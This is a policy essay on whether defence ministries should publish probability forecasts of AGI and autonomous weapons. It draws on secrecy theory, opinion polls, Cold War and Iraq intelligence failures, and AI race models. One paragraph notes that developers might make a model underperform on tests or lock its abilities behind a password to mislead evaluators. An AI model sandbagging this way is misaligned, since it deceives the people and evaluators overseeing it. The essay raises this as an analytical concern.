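Gutmann and Thompson's test seems to favour publishing a forecast such as a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2035. Such a forecast is harder to classify than an intercepted telephone call about a Chinese data centre, which is plainly a detail of carrying out the policy, but it is closer to a reason for having the policy. At the very least, the ministry would have to confirm that it has such forecasts. British ministers have not clearly done so, since Baroness Lloyd's reply in November 2025 left open whether a risk assessment existed.

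Mokrosinska objects to the simple version of the right to know. Citizens accept a democratic government's authority even when they think a particular law is mistaken, so that authority doesn't depend on their judging each decision. They authorise the rules under which officials decide, and those rules can allow secrecy. On this view, a voter who has accepted a fair classification system has no automatic claim to see a forecast that officials properly classified under it.

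This objection is much weaker in the United States, where section 1535 favours publication. An official who moved every date into the classified annex would be straining a rule made by elected representatives. Britain has no equivalent law, so campaigners there have to rely on the more general argument that the public is owed reasons.

A minister also cannot settle the matter just by calling secrecy necessary. Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that necessity alone does not give a democratic government the authority to keep secrets. If a grave enough threat justifies an exception, each new threat becomes a reason to lower the threshold, until the rule no longer limits anything. One of her examples is the British government's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq. Ministers used a veto meant for exceptional circumstances,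 and the Information Commissioner observed that the most significant Cabinet proceedings would, by definition, always qualify. Ministers could easily treat AGI the same way, because it also sounds exceptional.

Sagar is more pessimistic, because he doubts that citizens can enforce their claim even if they have one. Nobody can publicly assess the harm of disclosing information without disclosing it. The executive therefore makes that judgement, even though people want to check the executive because it might abuse secrecy. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. If citizens insist on reasons, they may get only very general ones.

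His example is the American intelligence budget, which officials refused for decades to describe even in general terms. William Colby, a former CIA director, warned Congress that "if you disclose a single figure you will immediately get a debate" about why it had gone up or down, and that the answers would soon describe secret activities. A ministry could say the same about a published probability, because the first figure might be harmless, but MPs would want to know why it changed later.

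A government could instead publish its forecasts later, once they can do no harm. Jeremy Bentham thought that most secrets reach such a point, but he saw hardly any time limit on secrecy in defence and foreign relations. Publishing a one-year forecast about a foreign drone unit after five years would still let the public check the ministry's accuracy, but with the same delay, a forecast of AGI by 2035 would come out too late to affect the spending it was meant to guide.

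Sagar's doubts are a good reason to have somebody outside the ministry decide what stays secret, but they don't show that the public is owed nothing. He also describes the problem with letting officials argue from evidence that nobody else can see. In 2006 the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he couldn't give examples. If a defence secretary justified a $50 billion drone programme with a secret forecast, voters would likewise have to decide whether to trust the forecast without being able to dispute what it said.

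### What the ministry's number adds

Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive are already public. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals had a median of 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel with a median of 2050, but its definition is demanding. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. Companies publish their own expectations, and evaluators such as METR publish the measurements behind many of the forecasts.

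A defence ministry probably can't predict AGI much better than AI experts can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that these experts have no track record of predicting AGI and that their answers change substantially with the wording of the question. Military analysts have the same problems and usually know less about AI. Americans might not give a ministry's forecast much weight. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 US adults for a technology think tank, only 14 per cent chose the military as the institution they trusted most on AI decisions, while 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board and a quarter were unsure.

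The government's own forecasts can show readers what its policy rests on, which no other forecast can. Suppose that the ministry orders a crewed aircraft to serve until 2060, while its own analysts see a 60 per cent chance that uncrewed aircraft will outfight it by 2040. There may be a good explanation, such as a need for pilots in peacetime. Or perhaps nobody who signed the contract had read the forecast. MPs could find out which only if they knew about the 60 per cent estimate. Publishing it would be useful even if the analysts were wrong about 2040, because the public would learn that the spending was based on a mistaken belief, or on no belief at all.

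There may well be no such number. A ministry required to publish one might ask a junior official to produce it and then carry on planning as before. The published figure would appear to reflect the ministry's policy but would not. A ministry could reduce this risk by listing, beside each forecast, the decisions that used it.

Legislators who lack an official estimate rely on someone else's. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to Westminster Brief, peers heard that superintelligent AI might come "possibly as early as 2030" and that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. His company is trying to build very powerful AI. He may be right, but Parliament had no government estimate to compare with his.

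The ministry has a clearer advantage in forecasting foreign weapons, because its analysts see intelligence that public forecasters cannot. But these forecasts are also the most likely to expose a source. The ministry can publish its probability of AGI with little risk. Readers would learn more from its probability that a particular army will let drones choose their own targets, but releasing it would be riskier.

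### Alarm, markets and misread percentages

Officials may worry that publishing a high probability of AGI within a few years would frighten people. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar concern in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that worry about unemployment rose only modestly across the three dated groups combined. Of the three dates, only 2060 raised it significantly on its own, perhaps because it seemed more believable. Support for policies such as retraining hardly changed.

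The experiment suggests that publishing forecasts is unlikely to cause panic, but also that it may not make the public prepare, because many readers may ignore the forecasts. However, the experiment was about jobs, and people might react more strongly to a defence secretary announcing a date for autonomous weapons on television than to a paragraph in a survey. Even so, ministers do little to keep the public calm by avoiding percentages, since "a dangerous tipping point" is at least as frightening as "a 20 per cent chance by 2030" and less useful for planning.

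A ministry that hides a forecast to avoid objections to its policy has a worse reason than one that hides it to protect an intelligence agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kant's view that an aim must be unjust if avowing it would inevitably provoke universal opposition. Real opposition is never universal, and some of it is mistaken, so a policy isn't unjust just because it fails to persuade everybody. But in a democracy, expecting voters to disagree is a poor reason to keep a forecast secret.

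An official estimate might also move share prices, especially if it put AGI much earlier than investors expected. Governments already publish inflation and employment figures that move prices, and they manage the risk by releasing them at a fixed time. A regular schedule would work for forecasts too, and would make each release less of a surprise. Keeping a forecast secret also creates a market problem, because every official who has read it knows something that other investors don't.

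Misunderstanding is a more serious worry, but experiments suggest that the ministry can reduce it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports, such as one saying that Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors had in mind. The researchers then measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, when the official range is 5 to 20, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a combined 19:

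> Overlap = (15 − 5) ÷ (20 − 1) = 53 per cent

Readers' interpretations of the probability phrases overlapped with the official ranges by an average of 32 per cent when they saw words alone, and 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Readers improved much less when they could click through to a table or hold the mouse over the phrase to see the range. In an earlier study of climate reports, people opened the table only about one time in eight.

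"Unlikely", the word the NCSC used for fully automated cyber attacks, caused the most trouble of the four phrases tested. Readers of the NCSC's report have to remember the yardstick from the start of the report when they reach that judgement. "Unlikely (25–35 per cent)" would probably serve them better, and the ministry could even give the numbers alone. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges, with or without accompanying words, worked better than words alone.

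The European food safety regulator's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites evidence that readers agree more closely on how likely something is when the probability is given first as a number and then in words. It also warns that people who read "more than X" tend to imagine extreme values. A ministry that wrote "more than 10 per cent" to be cautious might therefore cause more alarm than one that wrote "10 to 15 per cent".

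Some misreading would remain. Even with the brackets, the average overlap was only two-thirds, and Wintle and colleagues tested research volunteers, more than half of them Australian, rather than people reading headlines in a hurry. But the participants who saw only words, which is what governments publish now, did much worse.

### Estimates about rivals

Forecasts about other countries' weapons can change what the public is willing to support. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries were developing such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons*, strong support roughly doubled to 25 per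 cent in the survey of 3,128 adults, which Gallup conducted in April and May 2025.

In other polls too, many Americans apparently want nobody to have autonomous weapons, but don't want to fall behind if somebody does. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that fire on targets autonomously. Morning Consult found that only 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, but 71 per cent agreed with researching them to defend against enemies who might use them.

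People outside the United States have similar reservations. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including Britain, the United States and China. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. More surprisingly, so were people who saw greater risks in AI generally. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as a strategic necessity. A survey taken at one moment can't show that fear causes support, but this one gives a ministry little reason to assume that a frightening forecast would turn the public against its weapons.

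If a rival's progress can decide whether people support a weapon, then they have a strong claim to know how likely that progress is. Gallup's question asked people to suppose that the rival was already ahead, whereas a real forecast might give it a 30 per cent chance. Nobody knows how support would respond to that. If it rose in proportion, it would reach only about 43 per cent:

> 39 + 0.3 × (53 − 39) = 43

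If a minister says only that rivals "may" be building such weapons, voters can imagine a probability close to 100 per cent, and the minister may get nearer to the 53. Publishing the forecast probability would make that harder.

The same poll is also a reason not to let the ministry choose what to publish. An official who wants money for autonomous weapons could release an estimate that a rival is close to success and classify one that the rival is struggling. The public would then get a false picture even if every published figure were honest. The ministry should therefore fix its list of questions in advance and publish every answer it can safely release on the same schedule. If its estimate of a rival's chances fell from 40 to 15 per cent just before a vote on its own drone budget, voters would need to see the new figure as well as the old one.

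## Whether publication makes forecasts better or worse

Even if a ministry answered a fixed list of questions on a fixed schedule, it might publish worse forecasts than it would have written in secret. Analysts who know that ministers, journalists and foreign embassies will read their percentages have reasons to move them towards the figure everyone else has given, towards the one their minister would like, or towards 50 per cent so that they never look badly wrong. Supporters of publication reply that outsiders catch mistakes that colleagues miss, and that public scores make careless forecasting embarrassing.

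In October 2007 Mike McConnell, the US director of national intelligence, made it official policy that agencies should not declassify the "key judgments" of National Intelligence Estimates, the few pages that summarise the American agencies' most authoritative joint assessments. One reason, quoted in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (Aftergood, 2007), was that analysts who expected publication might "adopt less bold approaches". Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed, saying it was hard to write a summary without wondering how a sentence would read in The New York Times. Michael Tanji, who had contributed to more than one estimate, replied that public opinion was not a consideration.

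Both men were speaking from experience, and neither compared estimates written for the public with estimates written in secret. Analysts also hedge in forecasts that aren't meant for the public. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes scored were writing for officials, and they gave probabilities too close to 50 per cent.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. In a secret estimate that December, American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to that estimate.

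Later estimates were lower but still too high. In February 1960 analysts projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, and they had hardly changed this by the presidential election in November. In September 1961 they estimated that there were 10 to 25, which also turned out to be a little high, so the February 1960 projection was at least five times too high. These figures are in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which includes a secret review by Howard Stoertz, a CIA official.

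The intelligence agencies published none of these estimates. But according to Stoertz, both defenders and critics of the administration publicly used their general conclusions, and sometimes their specific ones. People compared the Soviet force that analysts expected with the force that America planned to build, which the analysts had not done, and called the difference a gap.

Voters heard about the missile gap but not how little evidence there was for it. Sherman Kent, who had tried to standardise the meaning of probability words, drafted a briefing note in February 1961 that called the evidence on missile production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave them out. The analysts had also decided that the lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none.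 The Air Force often dissented with higher numbers and the Army with lower ones.

Publishing the full estimates would have shown people the doubts and dissents, but it probably wouldn't have corrected the numbers. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959, but the estimates stayed wrong. The analysts lacked photographs of the places where the missiles might be. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission in late 1961.

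The lack of better photographs was only part of the problem. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence but estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, apparently because they started from different assumptions. Outsiders can challenge an assumption without seeing secret photographs, but only if somebody has published it.

The episode fits poorly with McConnell's argument. The American analysts expected no publicity and were bold, but they were badly wrong, and their work still featured in an election despite its secrecy.

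### Iraqi weapons in public and in private

In the autumn of 2002 the American and British governments published intelligence to win support for acting against Iraq. The CIA's October white paper was supposed to be the public version of a new secret estimate. But Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a July draft of the white paper, two months before Congress insisted on the estimate.

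The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two texts. The table shows some of the differences reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that" Iraq has resumed it | Iraq has resumed it |
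| Drones for biological weapons | Air Force intelligence disagrees | No mention of the disagreement |
| Delivery of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers or agents | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

Officials told the committee that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for stylistic reasons, because the white paper would represent the whole government. The official who oversaw the estimate could not say who had added the words about the homeland.

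Treverton (2013) recalls in *CIA Support to Policymakers* that a presidential commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* that senators disagreed about whether the administration had pressured the analysts. Restoring the caveats would not have corrected the estimate, but a member of Congress who read "we have little specific information" would have had a reason to doubt the tonnage that followed.

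The British dossier of 24 September 2002 was published as the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which had never produced a public document before. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* (2016) found that the government wanted the committee's authority behind a document meant to "make the case". In the foreword, Tony Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, but the intelligence had not established this. In March the JIC had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy", although Blair later told MPs that more arrived over the next six months (Hansard, 2004).

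The part of the dossier that the analysts were responsible for also left out caveats. A secret assessment of 9 September had cited a report that Iraq could no longer make warheads that spread chemical and biological agents effectively, and would need six months to recover the ability. The dossier omitted this. It also said that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that this was thought to mean battlefield munitions rather than long-range missiles. The Butler Review, an official inquiry that reported in 2004, concluded that publishing in the JIC's name had placed "more weight" on the intelligence "than it could bear".

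Publication also seems to have made the judgements harder to revise. The Iraq Inquiry found that they went unchallenged until the invasion in March 2003, while the government used the dossier as a baseline for judging Iraq's statements and the UN inspections. The inspectors' generally negative results should have prompted officials to re-examine the intelligence. But Blair had told the public there was no doubt, so lowering the estimate would have meant admitting a mistake while preparing for war.

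Outside criticism eventually improved how analysts worked. According to evidence given to the Iraq Inquiry, the front page of each JIC assessment since the Butler Review has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. American estimates also began to include an explanation of their probability words. But these changes followed a war and investigations by people who could read the secret files. Ordinary readers of the dossier could not have known which warnings were missing.

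### An accurate estimate of Iran that misled people

In November 2007 American intelligence agencies completed a 140-page estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, with 1,500 source notes. Following McConnell's new policy, the agency heads decided on 27 November not to release any of it. President Bush overruled them that weekend, and three pages of key judgments came out on 3 December.

Treverton gives several reasons for the reversal. The agencies' previous judgement, from 2005, was already public, and the United States had used it to persuade other countries to pressure Iran. Officials also expected the new judgement to leak. FAS noted that Congress had asked for an unclassified summary. In Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets* (2008), Steven Aftergood, who runs a project on government secrecy, called it "inconceivable" to withhold the finding when presidential advisers were suggesting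 an attack on Iran might be imminent.

The first sentence stated, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. A footnote limited "nuclear weapons program" to weapon design and secret work on uranium. It excluded Iran's declared enrichment, although enrichment would largely determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. The agencies still thought Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015.

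Few people noticed the footnote. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory", and Bush said support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China. Some of the administration's supporters accused the analysts of trying to influence policy and blamed two senior officials by name.

But the main finding held up. Intelligence chiefs were still repeating it in early 2012. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council that produced the estimate, writes in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that later reviews confirmed it several times.

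The analysts wrote boldly for a small audience that knew the subject, as McConnell wanted, and so they left out background that the public needed. In January 2009 McConnell called this his own mistake. In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), he says that if he had expected publication, he would have begun by explaining that a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a warhead and a delivery system, and that Iran had stopped work only on the warhead.

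McConnell still preferred to keep key judgments secret, but he now wanted analysts to include enough context to prevent misunderstanding if a president released them. Treverton similarly advises analysts to assume that their key judgments will become public. McConnell justified secrecy as a way to keep analysts frank, but it will no longer do that if they follow this advice and always write with the public in mind.

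Fingar instead recommends delaying the release of assessments on controversial subjects and protecting the analysts' identities. A ministry can easily protect identities by publishing under the name of an office, but delay may leave agencies more exposed to leaks. Squassoni (2007), writing soon after the release, thought estimates might be better kept secret because readers confuse information with judgements, but also saw that publishing them might protect the agencies from leaks. The missile gap suggests that this protection matters a good deal, since people who leak an estimate can choose the parts that suit them.

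A forecast of AGI could mislead in the same way as the Iran estimate. Suppose a ministry announces that a rival "has halted its AGI programme", meaning that the rival's army has closed its own laboratory. If private companies in that country are still training larger models, the expected date of AGI may not have changed. The ministry should give that date before the news about the laboratory.

### A forecasting market that never opened

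The Policy Analysis Market was a Pentagon research project to let members of the public trade on events in the Middle East. Hanson, one of its designers, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in each of eight countries for every quarter of the year. They could also bet on combinations of events, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The designers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

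The designers also included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colourful examples on a sample screen on the project's website. On 28 July 2003 Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project as "terrorism betting parlors", the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. The Pentagon dropped it the next day. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told senators "I share your shock", but also praised the imagination of the office responsible, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

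People still disagree about whether the senators' criticism was fair. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) describes a programme that would have sold contracts on assassinations, coups and missile attacks. Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. Science News reported that the developers had invited the public to suggest topics and speculated that these might include attacks and assassinations. That was foolish publicity, but a small part of the plan. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress asked before the cancellation whether the Pentagon could remove the offending parts.

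The market made no forecasts that anyone can score, so nobody knows whether it would have been accurate or useless. In an early simulation, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days. A later design did better in laboratory tests. The public reaction stopped the experiment from going ahead. When the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market in 2010, they put it on a classified network.

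Econlib (2005) reports Hanson's study of press coverage of the affair. The quickest reports were the most hostile, and slower ones were more favourable. Hanson had an obvious interest in this result, but it suggests that a ministry should not decide a forecasting programme's future as soon as bad headlines appear.

### What to publish, and when

None of these governments published forecasts on a regular schedule, so the cases can't show whether regular publication would make forecasts more accurate. They give only modest support to the idea that outsiders will correct mistakes, because satellites corrected the missile estimates and the search after the invasion of Iraq corrected the weapons estimates. They give even less support to the idea that secrecy keeps analysts accurate, since the secret estimates were badly wrong in both cases.

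Outside criticism should improve forecasts of AGI more than it improved forecasts of Soviet missiles. Much of the evidence is public, including test scores, research papers and chip sales, so a reader who disagrees with the ministry can often cite evidence. The main exceptions are unreleased models and foreign military projects, about which outsiders may know as little as they did about missile sites in Siberia.

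The cases are more useful as a guide to how a ministry should publish. Both documents on Iraq appeared when governments wanted support for a policy, and the Iran judgments were released after a weekend's thought. A fixed schedule stops ministers from choosing when to release a frightening forecast, and lets the ministry lower a forecast from 40 to 25 per cent without a special announcement. Lowering a forecast will be much harder for a minister who has published a single number to win a vote.

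The ministry also needs to publish its reasoning, with the sources removed, not just the most striking result. The Iran release contained about 2 per cent of the estimate. A useful public version would list the most important assumptions and include any dissent, naming the office behind it. A reader in 1960 who saw the Army's lower numbers would at least have known that the Army, with access to the same secrets, doubted the missile gap.

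Deciding whose name should be on the document is harder. The Butler Review preferred that the government draft such papers itself, have the JIC approve the intelligence in them, and publish without the JIC's name. This would keep analysts out of political arguments. The review also considered letting the JIC publish its own assessment with all the usual caveats, while ministers argued for their policy elsewhere, but accepted that such a paper might be less persuasive.

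The second arrangement suits forecasts better, because a forecast isn't supposed to persuade anyone to adopt a policy. A minister who thinks the analysts' 30 per cent is too low can say so in a speech. The analysts need to be free from making the government's case as well as in charge of the text. The JIC accepted ownership of the Iraq dossier, and the warnings were still left out. In 2005 the British government promised to separate its case from the JIC's assessment whenever it presented intelligence.

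### Who gains from an early or late date

During the missile gap, the Air Force's estimates of Soviet launchers were often higher than the CIA director's. The Air Force ran America's long-range missiles, so a larger Soviet force was a reason to give it more money. Its officers may still have been honest. They may have thought it safer to prepare for too many missiles than too few, or sincerely believed estimates that helped their budget, as people often do.

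Defence officials have similar reasons to favour particular dates in AI forecasts. An office that buys drones benefits from a forecast that a rival will soon have autonomous ones, while an air force that has just ordered crewed aircraft benefits from a later date, because an early one would raise the question of whether to cancel the order. Ministers may also prefer a distant date for AGI, since it lets them leave new laws, retraining and expensive civil preparations to their successors.

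Combining the forecasts of two such offices can hide their bias. If the drone office says 70 per cent and the air force says 10, the average of 40 per cent looks moderate, but it may reflect only the relative strength of two lobbies. The committee responsible for the Pentagon's January report includes the second-in-command of each American armed service. These officers know what their forces need, but they also have budgets to defend.

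Scoring does little to deter this kind of bias when the event is years away. An official who believes there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 but publishes 60 per cent worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.09. If AGI hasn't arrived, nobody will calculate the score until 2036, while the extra money could arrive next year. Forecasters with no stake in the budget would be a better safeguard, and publishing each office's dissents would let outsiders see whether those dissents always favour the office's own programmes.

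Publication may also encourage analysts to copy one another. If a ministry gives the same date as the public forecasting platforms and is wrong, many other forecasters will have made the same mistake. Most forecasters recently underestimated AI progress, so a ministry that copied them would have underestimated it too. To discourage copying, the ministry could have its analysts write down their own probabilities before they discuss outside forecasts, and then publish the range as well as the average.

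### Indicator questions

One remedy for slow scoring is to add indicator questions, which ask about nearer events whose outcomes should change the long-term estimate. The Policy Analysis Market's quarterly questions would have worked a little like this. For AGI, a ministry could ask whether an AI system will, by the end of 2028, plan and complete a three-month research project that an independent panel rates as highly as the work of experienced scientists.

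Suppose that the ministry gives AGI by 2035 a 40 per cent chance. It thinks this indicator has a 60 per cent chance of happening if AGI is going to arrive by then, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not:

> Chance of the indicator: (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.30
>
> Chance of AGI by 2035 if the indicator happens: 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 80 per cent
>
> Chance of AGI by 2035 if it does not: 0.16 ÷ 0.70 = 23 per cent

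If the ministry publishes these figures, outsiders can immediately check whether they are consistent. At the start of 2029 they can score the 30 per cent forecast and see whether the ministry has moved its estimate of AGI to about 80 or 23 per cent, depending on the result. The new estimate needn't match exactly, because other evidence may have appeared. But if the indicator was not met and the ministry still said 40 per cent, it would have to explain why. Publication therefore makes it harder for the ministry to keep a convenient date after the evidence has changed.

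A ministry needs many such questions before the scores mean much. Take an analyst who believes that events have an 80 per cent chance but cautiously publishes 60 per cent. On average, this hedging worsens the Brier score by 0.04 per question, but luck makes the difference vary from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The number of independent questions needed for the average difference to reach twice its standard error is:

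> (2 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04)² = 64

At 20 questions a year, that takes more than three years. It would take longer in practice, because errors about AI are rarely independent.

Good scores on indicators could show that the ministry is good at predicting events two years ahead, but they would not test the most important step, which is judging how strongly those events point to AGI. The 60 and 10 per cent figures in the example are judgements about a link that nobody has observed. An indicator can also become a poor sign of progress towards AGI if companies train their models specifically to pass it.

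Somebody also has to decide whether each indicator happened, which can be expensive. The designers of the Policy Analysis Market had hoped to cover the whole world but narrowed it to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much to judge what had happened in each country. Judging questions about secret command software would probably cost more and produce less conclusive answers.

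A ministry's choice of questions can make its forecasting look better than it is. Some of the most informative questions about autonomous weapons are unpleasant, such as whether a named army will, by the end of next year, let drones choose which people to kill. A ministry that remembered the 2003 outcry over the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market might ask about AI test scores instead, and build an excellent record on questions that have little to do with war.

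## Whether publication helps rivals or speeds up an arms race

If a ministry published the chance that a named army will let drones choose which people to kill, that army would read the forecast too. Officials who object to publication usually have three harms in mind, although they often confuse them. Publication could expose how the ministry learned something, reveal how far ahead or behind the ministry thinks its own country is, or frighten a rival into moving faster. Each harm needs a different precaution, and basing forecasts on public evidence prevents only some of the damage.

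### Sources, gaps and haste

If analysts build a forecast from public test scores, research papers and chip sales, a rival who reads it learns nothing about informants or intercepted calls. But analysts can't forget the intelligence they have read, so if an informant has told them about an unusually strong secret model, they will probably predict more capable AI even when they cite only public sources. A ministry can avoid this by having people without access to intelligence make the forecast.

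Such people could do much of the work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends serious intelligence work on China's progress towards AGI, but expects public information to support some of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists questions that would help measure an American lead, such as how good China's best chips are and how much chip smuggling goes on, both of which outsiders already study.

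A rival can also fake public evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that developers might make a model underperform on tests, or lock some of its abilities behind a password. If the Pentagon announced that it would raise its estimate once a Chinese model passed a particular test, a secretive developer would know which test to make its model fail. Companies that want customers have an incentive to show what their models can do, so this matters most for military projects.

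The second harm, revealing the gap, depends on how the ministry words its question. A 40 per cent chance that somebody will build AGI by 2035 reveals hardly anything about who is ahead. If the ministry splits that into 30 per cent for an American developer building it first and 10 per cent for a Chinese one, it reveals who it thinks is ahead. Senator Banks asked the Pentagon for a closely related figure, its current estimate of the gap in capability. Chinese officials could make their own estimate from public evidence, and they know more about their own secret projects. They would, however, learn about American mistakes. If the Pentagon published an estimated American lead of two years when the true lead was three months, they would learn that their secrecy was working.

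Relying on public evidence does not prevent the third harm, because a rival reacts to the forecast date and to who published it. The effect should be small if the ministry only repeats what surveys have reported. But a government's name gives the forecast more weight, and rivals may not distinguish clearly between a government and its companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as a sign of American state power.

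Publishing a forecast might also frighten a rival into attacking, not just into hurrying. Patell and Guest consider whether a state might attack the United States first because it expects American AI to threaten its survival. They note that researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, and that AI may never give anyone an advantage that large. But the fear could be dangerous even if it were mistaken, so an official forecast that "we will have decisive superiority by 2031" would be especially risky to publish.

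### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

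A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the equilibrium levels of safety are as follows, with a maximum of 1:

> Nobody knows any team's capability: s = μ ÷ 2e
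>
> Each team knows only its own capability: s = own capability ÷ (1 + e)
>
> Both teams know both capabilities: the leader's s = its lead ÷ e

Suppose that μ is 2, enmity is 1, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If somebody publishes both figures, the laggard sees that it is only 0.2 behind and drops all its precautions to catch up. The leader then has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay in front, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

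If the laggard's capability is 0.4 instead, publication cuts the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to zero, because the leader can then take every precaution and still win.

The overall effect of openness therefore depends on how often the teams are close in capability. The next table gives averages over all possible pairs of capabilities, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows anything | If each team knows only its own capability | If both teams know everything |
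|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A low μ means that a team gains more from cutting corners than from skill. Those races are the most dangerous, but learning about the rival doesn't make them worse, and at moderate enmity it makes them safer. Such openness raises the risk only in the two rows where skill matters more.

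In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is always safest. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A good forecast of AGI removes some of that ignorance, at least for the government that wrote it, even if the forecast is kept secret. This is therefore more an argument against forecasting than against publication.

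The model's result depends mostly on three assumptions: the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead; every precaution slows a team down; and each team chooses its level of safety once, with no chance to negotiate or to respond to what the other does. Later models relax the first and third assumptions, and their results are more favourable to openness.

### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. They use almost the same set-up, but a state's lead now gives it only a better chance of winning:

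> Chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the gap between the two scores, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20.

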